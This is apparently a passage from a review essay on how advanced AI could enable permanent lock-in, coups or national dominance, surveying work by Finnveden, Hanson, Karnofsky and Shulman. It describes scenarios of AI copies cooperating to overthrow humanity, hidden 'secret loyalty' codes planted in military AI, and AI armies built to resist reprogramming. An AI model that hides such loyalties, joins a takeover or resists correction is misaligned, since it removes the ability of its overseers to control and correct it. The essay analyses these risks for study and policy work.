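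A regime would probably need much less than this. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving to set up a rival civilisation in space. They are most uncertain about hacking, since one successful attack might do more damage in a world with very centralised power.

"AGI and Lock-In" treats natural disasters as a lesser threat. It cites Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster permanently destroys civilisation. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking out the sun and killing plants, and AI systems could run on nuclear power. Aliens might eventually be a threat, though probably not for billions of years.

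### How likely, and would it always be bad?

The authors describe their arguments about storage and outside disruption as solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, although they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a regime could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if aliens don't interfere.

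"AGI and Lock-In" spends only a few pages on whether anyone would build such a regime. One argument is that if society has some fixed chance of entering a permanent state each year, it will eventually do so. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the chance of doing so within a thousand years is 63%. The argument is weaker if the yearly chance falls over time, perhaps because people learn to guard against it. The authors also think lock-in could happen gradually. A ruler might start by trying to make the regime safe for a few decades, then find that making it safe for centuries requires little more.

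Other estimates are fairly low. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. These are all guesses, but Caplan's show how much of his worry was about world government.

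Stability could also be useful for protecting human rights, maintaining a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or preventing anyone from ever locking in something worse. A dominant institution could stop revolutions while still letting people change its policies by voting. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that he would prefer to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023), but he similarly thinks society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

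The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argued that a central power strong enough to restrain competition between values might itself take over and impose its own values. This is a serious problem for any plan to protect democracy through a dominant institution. The voting would last only as long as the AI systems enforcing it remained loyal to the voters, and whoever designed those systems would have an unusually good opportunity to cheat.

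### Hanson's doubts about value drift

Hanson also argued that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values the same. Companies, clubs and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a lot. Software can last forever too, but it changes and "consistently rots". He saw good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where the other things it learned wouldn't change them.

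He was replying to MacAskill. *AGI and Lock-In* came out two months later and has a partial answer. Firms and nations change because new people join them and old members change their minds. Software changes too, because programmers edit it, and old programs stop working when the systems around them change. But an exact copy of the original can still be kept in principle, and an institution that kept one could go back to it.

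However, the old copy would have to understand a new world before it could make decisions about it. Somebody would have to explain the past ten thousand years, and the explanation could itself change the copy's mind. Briefing many copies in different ways would help to reveal this, but not if they all changed their minds in the same direction. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against a regime that wants to keep growing and learning than against one willing to stagnate, which could avoid most of the problem.

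### If the AI systems turn out disloyal

A lasting regime would need AI systems that stay loyal in a crisis, and good behaviour in training might not guarantee that. AI soldiers that were loyal in training, for example, might not stay loyal during an uprising.

Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers kept building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to align them, an AI takeover would be more likely than a return to ordinary human politics.

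The authors also assume that a dominant institution would have plenty of time and money to make its AI systems loyal. A coup leader would have much less of both, but would need the systems to stay loyal only through the coup and for some years afterwards, not for a million years. Unreliable alignment probably makes a coup riskier, but plotters have often depended on unreliable people.

### Starting from dominance

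The largest gap in the argument of "AGI and Lock-In" is that it doesn't explain how one person or a small group could become dominant against the will of most of the world's powers. It starts from a scenario in which most of those powers have agreed to create a dominant institution. Karnofsky had already identified this difficulty in 2021. He thought that technology could remove most sources of change within a society, but that competition between societies might well continue.

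This limits what the paper can show about coups. A dictator who controlled one country with loyal AI might be safe from rebellion and might avoid the succession problem, but foreign armies would still be a threat. To rule indefinitely, the dictator would have to defeat the other powers, reach a lasting settlement with them, or be able to hold off any attack.

Caplan thought it very unlikely that an AI breakthrough would let one country dominate the others, as Bostrom had suggested it might. He argued that, with modern communications, no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He assumes that reshaping world politics takes longer than copying a technology, which might not be true if AI greatly speeds up research and weapons production.

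## Karnofsky and Shulman on military and economic dominance, 2021 to 2024

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that whoever trains the first human-level AI would already have enough computing power to run a vast number of copies of it. This is a reason to think that even a short lead in AI could be valuable to a country, which Caplan doubted.

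### Several hundred million copies

Bostrom and others had mostly imagined AI defeating humanity through superintelligence, for instance by inventing weapons that no human could design. Karnofsky thought this was possible, but he also thought that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

His estimate rests on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run this many copies for a year:

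10³⁰ ÷ (3.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 320 million

That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of copies, because they could earn money to rent more computers or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If training took 10²⁶ operations, which is closer to the largest training runs of the mid-2020s, the same division would give about 32,000 copies, comparable to the staff of a large company rather than the population of a large country. The number could be higher, because a system that took less computation to train might also take less to run, and developers usually own more computing power than one training run uses.

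The post is about AI systems acting for themselves, and Karnofsky assumes that they all cooperate to overthrow humanity. He can therefore dismiss the objection that companies and governments with AI would keep each other in check. That objection is much stronger against a human trying to seize power, whose rivals would have loyal AI of their own. In other ways the human's task is easier, because a president or chief executive already has staff, buildings and the legal right to run the computers, whereas Karnofsky's AI systems have to recruit human allies and find servers that nobody can switch off.

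### Competition and caution

In a series of posts in 2021, Karnofsky argued that AI able to automate research would create a feedback loop, in which more resources lead to more ideas and more ideas lead to more resources. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (2023), he supposed that this loop might produce hundreds of years' worth of progress in a few months. A country only a few months ahead of others could then have technology effectively centuries ahead of theirs. He compared this to how a few smallish European states took over much of the world.

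Karnofsky calls one response "competition", which means helping a favoured country or company develop advanced AI first. Another is "caution", which means trying to prevent a disaster from misaligned AI. He thinks it matters enormously who leads, but that people are too drawn to competition because they enjoy helping the good guys win and are overconfident about who the good guys are. He also worries that urging American policymakers to race could produce a reckless national project and prompt other governments to start their own.

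He suggests that people might trust developers more if they are willing to fall behind for safety. Evenly matched rivals could also agree in advance to share territory and resources, though he doesn't know how anyone would enforce the deal. Neither idea would do much to restrain a trusted leader who later decided to keep all the power.

The post comes closest to discussing coups in its appendix, where Karnofsky calls it a "live risk" that one person or a small coalition could end up ruling the world. But he says the appendix ignores any special role for AI, so he doesn't explain how AI might put such a ruler in power. That July, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), he also discussed how aligned AI could be catastrophic.

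### Robots that build robots

Karnofsky thanked Shulman for discussing the 2022 post with him. Shulman had already written about loyal copies in his 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He considered groups of copied human minds, running as software, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

In June 2023, Shulman explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast how an advantage in computing could become an advantage in factories. He expected AI to improve its own software first, because better software immediately upgrades every chip already in use. By his estimate, software progress was doubling the effective power of those chips about every eight months, and automated research might cut that to four months, then two, then one. Each doubling might take 25% to 35% more work than the last, but if the AI workforce is effectively twice as productive by then,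 the doubling would take only about two-thirds as long.

The coups report cites Davidson's earlier study of takeoff speeds. Shulman said that the study grew out of his own work and that he had advised on it.

AI would then need robots or people to do physical work. The world made only a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, so Shulman imagines people doing the manual work at first, with AI coaching them through phones and headsets. Meanwhile, car factories would switch to making robots, much as American factories switched to making weapons in the Second World War. He reckons that the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year, could produce a billion human-sized robots a year from the same mass of machinery. At 1.5 tonnes a car, that allows a plausible 90 kg or so per robot, although a robot hand is harder to make than a car door.

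The robots could then build more factories, which would build more robots. Companies usually spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. To double within a year, an industry would have to recover most of that cost in the first year, which Shulman estimates would raise its capital costs about tenfold. He thinks mass production, better designs and no longer having to pay wages could offset the increase. The robot industry would then double in less than a year, and later within months.

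Shulman gave more evidence a year later in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. A $30,000 chip that did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. In the sunniest places, the best solar panels take about eight months to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and he thinks further progress could cut this to about one month. Duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in a couple of days, so growth faster than any economy has achieved is at least physically possible.

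Much slower growth would still change the balance of power. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 3% a year, the first will be about 28 times as large as the second after five years.

### Outfighting or outgrowing everyone else

A larger industrial base could make more weapons, and Shulman expects them to be better too. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which guided weapons helped the American-led coalition win an extremely lopsided victory over forces whose technology was only a few decades older. Drones that needed no operators could be tiny and number in the trillions. Some might find and sabotage a rival's nuclear weapons, and thousands of interceptors could be ready for each remaining missile.

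A country one or two years behind might then be unable to defend itself or retaliate. This would give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage, based as much on production as on invention. If it could disarm its rivals with few casualties, it would also have fewer moral reasons not to do so.

The leader might not need to attack. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on oceans and other places where nobody uses it, and space contains far more energy and material. If robots doubled every month, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year, so a country with a one-year lead could occupy most of the unclaimed resources before anyone else arrived. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but somebody would have to enforce it against the leader's robots. Rivals that later got equally good AI might still remain permanently behind because they would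 have nowhere to expand.

### What might slow the leader down

Most economists consider growth on this scale very unlikely. Their most common objection is that AI would make some things cheap but leave others slow and expensive, and that the slow parts would limit the whole economy. Shulman thinks many of them are assuming that AI couldn't manage a company or control a robot. His reply is fair for the period after AI can do every job, but it leaves open how long the last few jobs will take to automate.

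Physical bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Wiblin pointed out that chip factories take years to build, and that larger and more complicated organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Shulman answered that chip companies expand cautiously because they might lose money, not because they have reached a technical limit. He also said that large animals grow slowly partly because they have to find food, and that farm chickens given plenty of food become huge in six weeks.

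But an industrial system, unlike a chicken, needs parts from thousands of suppliers. If one essential machine took two years to make, the whole system might have to wait for it. Monthly doubling therefore seems much less certain than yearly doubling, though yearly doubling would be enough for the 28-fold gap.

Trade could also spread the gains. The leading chipmaker is in Taiwan, and its most advanced chip-printing machines come from a single Dutch company. These countries could demand a share of the benefits, or cut off supplies to a country that seemed to be seeking domination. The leading country could try to make everything itself, but this would take time and might reveal its plans.

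Davidson took up the question in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), which Forethought published four months after the coups report. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson argued that AI could make growth accelerate as an economy expands, which would let a country that starts ahead keep increasing its share of world output.

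For example, if a rival follows the same growth path one year behind, the leader's economy is twice as large while both double yearly, and 4,096 times as large once both double monthly. The rival can narrow the gap by copying technology, and it should eventually catch up when the leader runs out of room to grow, unless the leader has already taken the resources the rival would need.

This argument is about countries, but it also matters for coups, because someone who seized a country that was outgrowing all the others might later dominate them too.

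Wiblin also asked why growth hadn't already started to speed up, since growth rates had been flat or falling for 50 years. Shulman replied that computers could still do only a small share of the economy's work. He said that each doubling of computing power had historically produced only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and that this fraction should rise as AI learns to do more. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes past slow growth weak evidence for or against his forecast.

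### Who the machines obey

Part two of Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview, from July 2024, is the closest forerunner of the coups report. In it, Wiblin asked how a democracy could stop a government from using powerful new AI to stay in office.

Shulman said that coups are prevented today partly because parties that lose elections usually accept the result, expecting decent treatment and another chance to win. Soldiers and officials who would refuse to join a coup also help prevent one, but AI could suddenly replace them. Once machines make up most of the security forces, he said, protecting democracy depends on "the loyalties of those machines". Dafoe had already noted that autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers' consent, and Shulman asked what could replace that consent as a safeguard.

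Wiblin noted that people currently want autonomous weapons to follow human instructions, but that an army of machines all obeying the same general would be extremely unstable. Shulman agreed that the machines should refuse illegal orders, as the law requires of human soldiers.

Illegal orders may be hard to identify. Shulman mentioned crises in Latin America in which the president and congress were on opposite sides, the supreme court was divided, and the army ended up choosing the winner. An automated army would face the same choice. He proposed using AI to work through many possible crises in advance, and giving courts the power to rule very quickly when a dispute arises. This would help most when a president was clearly breaking the law, and less if the president had already filled the court with allies.

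If machines refused a president's order, the president could tell an engineer to reprogram them. Malinowski raised this objection in 2012, warning that a government could switch off a weapon's ethics. Shulman answers that the machines must also resist illegal attempts to change them.

This is probably the riskiest of his proposals. A misaligned army that could resist reprogramming might treat a legitimate repair as an attack, and it might then be impossible to correct. Shulman said the plan would require solving the alignment problem. It would also require a way for the machines to recognise a lawful change, perhaps by checking that several independent authorities had approved it.

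### Rival auditors and a supermajority

Someone still has to decide what the machines will be loyal to. Shulman compared this to supervising an election, where a referee from only one party would not be very trustworthy. He wanted rival political factions to examine the AI systems together, test how they would behave in a crisis, and approve their motives by a large supermajority, so that a party with 51% of the seats could not make the army loyal to itself.

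One of his examples, the US Federal Election Commission, also shows a weakness of this approach. Its six seats are normally split between the two parties, and it needs four votes to act, so it often deadlocks. A deadlock over an army's loyalties could leave outdated rules in place, or tempt the government to go ahead without approval.

Joint auditing also works only if the auditors can find anything hidden in an AI system, such as a secret code that makes it switch sides. Shulman warned that a military contractor could use such a code to make the US armed forces work for the contractor. The coups report later called such hidden arrangements secret loyalties. Shulman said aircraft makers could also hide switches in their products, but would gain much less from them. He also worried about AI helping a president overthrow democracy against the will of Congress.

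In 2024, Shulman thought it would be very difficult to rule out a hidden code in a finished system. Even intelligence agencies can't find every flaw in a program like Windows. Wiblin suggested letting each side inspect the training data and then retrain the model from scratch. Shulman thought this would help, but pointed out that people had slipped deliberate flaws into software whose code anyone could read.

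He suggested having several AI systems vote on decisions, or training a system further so that any hidden habits could no longer control its behaviour. In part one, he had proposed that rival countries build a system together and inspect everything that goes into it. Joint inspection seems more promising than searching the finished system, because a plotter would have to get past the inspectors at every stage. But a company would have to reveal its most valuable secrets to its critics.

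### Why so few people discussed it

Wiblin asked whether people appreciated how important these rules would be. Shulman said few people discussed them because they didn't apply much to the AI of 2024, which could make soldiers more effective but couldn't run and maintain a whole army. He understood the case for keeping humans in control of weapons. But he thought that in a world with thousands of robots for every person, having an army without AI would be close to having no army, so a ban would work only if countries could stop anyone from breaking it.

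If Shulman is right about the speed of change, it may be too late to act once the problem is visible. He said that serving a four- or five-year term during such rapid growth would be like a British prime minister taking office in 1800 and still being there today. He suggested that countries might need to hold elections more often. Wiblin replied that the United States would probably have to amend its constitution to do this, which would be extremely difficult.

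His views on the AI race are in some tension with his worries about coups. His first choice is an international agreement to control the pace of AI development. Failing that, he prefers a coordinated race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend an extra six months or more on preventing accidents and coups. But that lead would also make the leading government a much more attractive target for anyone plotting to take it over.

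### Better government, or just more obedient officials

Shulman thought the world would probably avoid both human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism, partly because honest AI advisers could make governments work better. In his main example, COVID-19, such advisers could have told Chinese leaders early on how much damage the outbreak might do, and shown an American president which delays were holding up a vaccine. Voters could ask similar systems which policies had worked, and he thought the effect could be enormous even if only 5% acted on the answers. AI could also give watchdogs the capacity to check every major government decision.

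However, he also said that AI would solve the shortage of capable people leaders trust, which prevents them from getting things done. A president could use AI staff to push a vaccine past slow officials, but could also use them to push through an illegal plan that officials were stalling because they objected to it. AI advice therefore seems much safer when the legislature, the courts and the opposition have it too.

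Shulman saw a similar danger in authoritarian countries. He attributed the collapse of the Soviet Union to Gorbachev, who rose to the top while privately thinking much of the system was terrible, and then refused to hold it together by force. A ruling party could use AI to maximize its members' scores on a loyalty test, and anyone who rose to the top might then sincerely believe whatever the party wanted.
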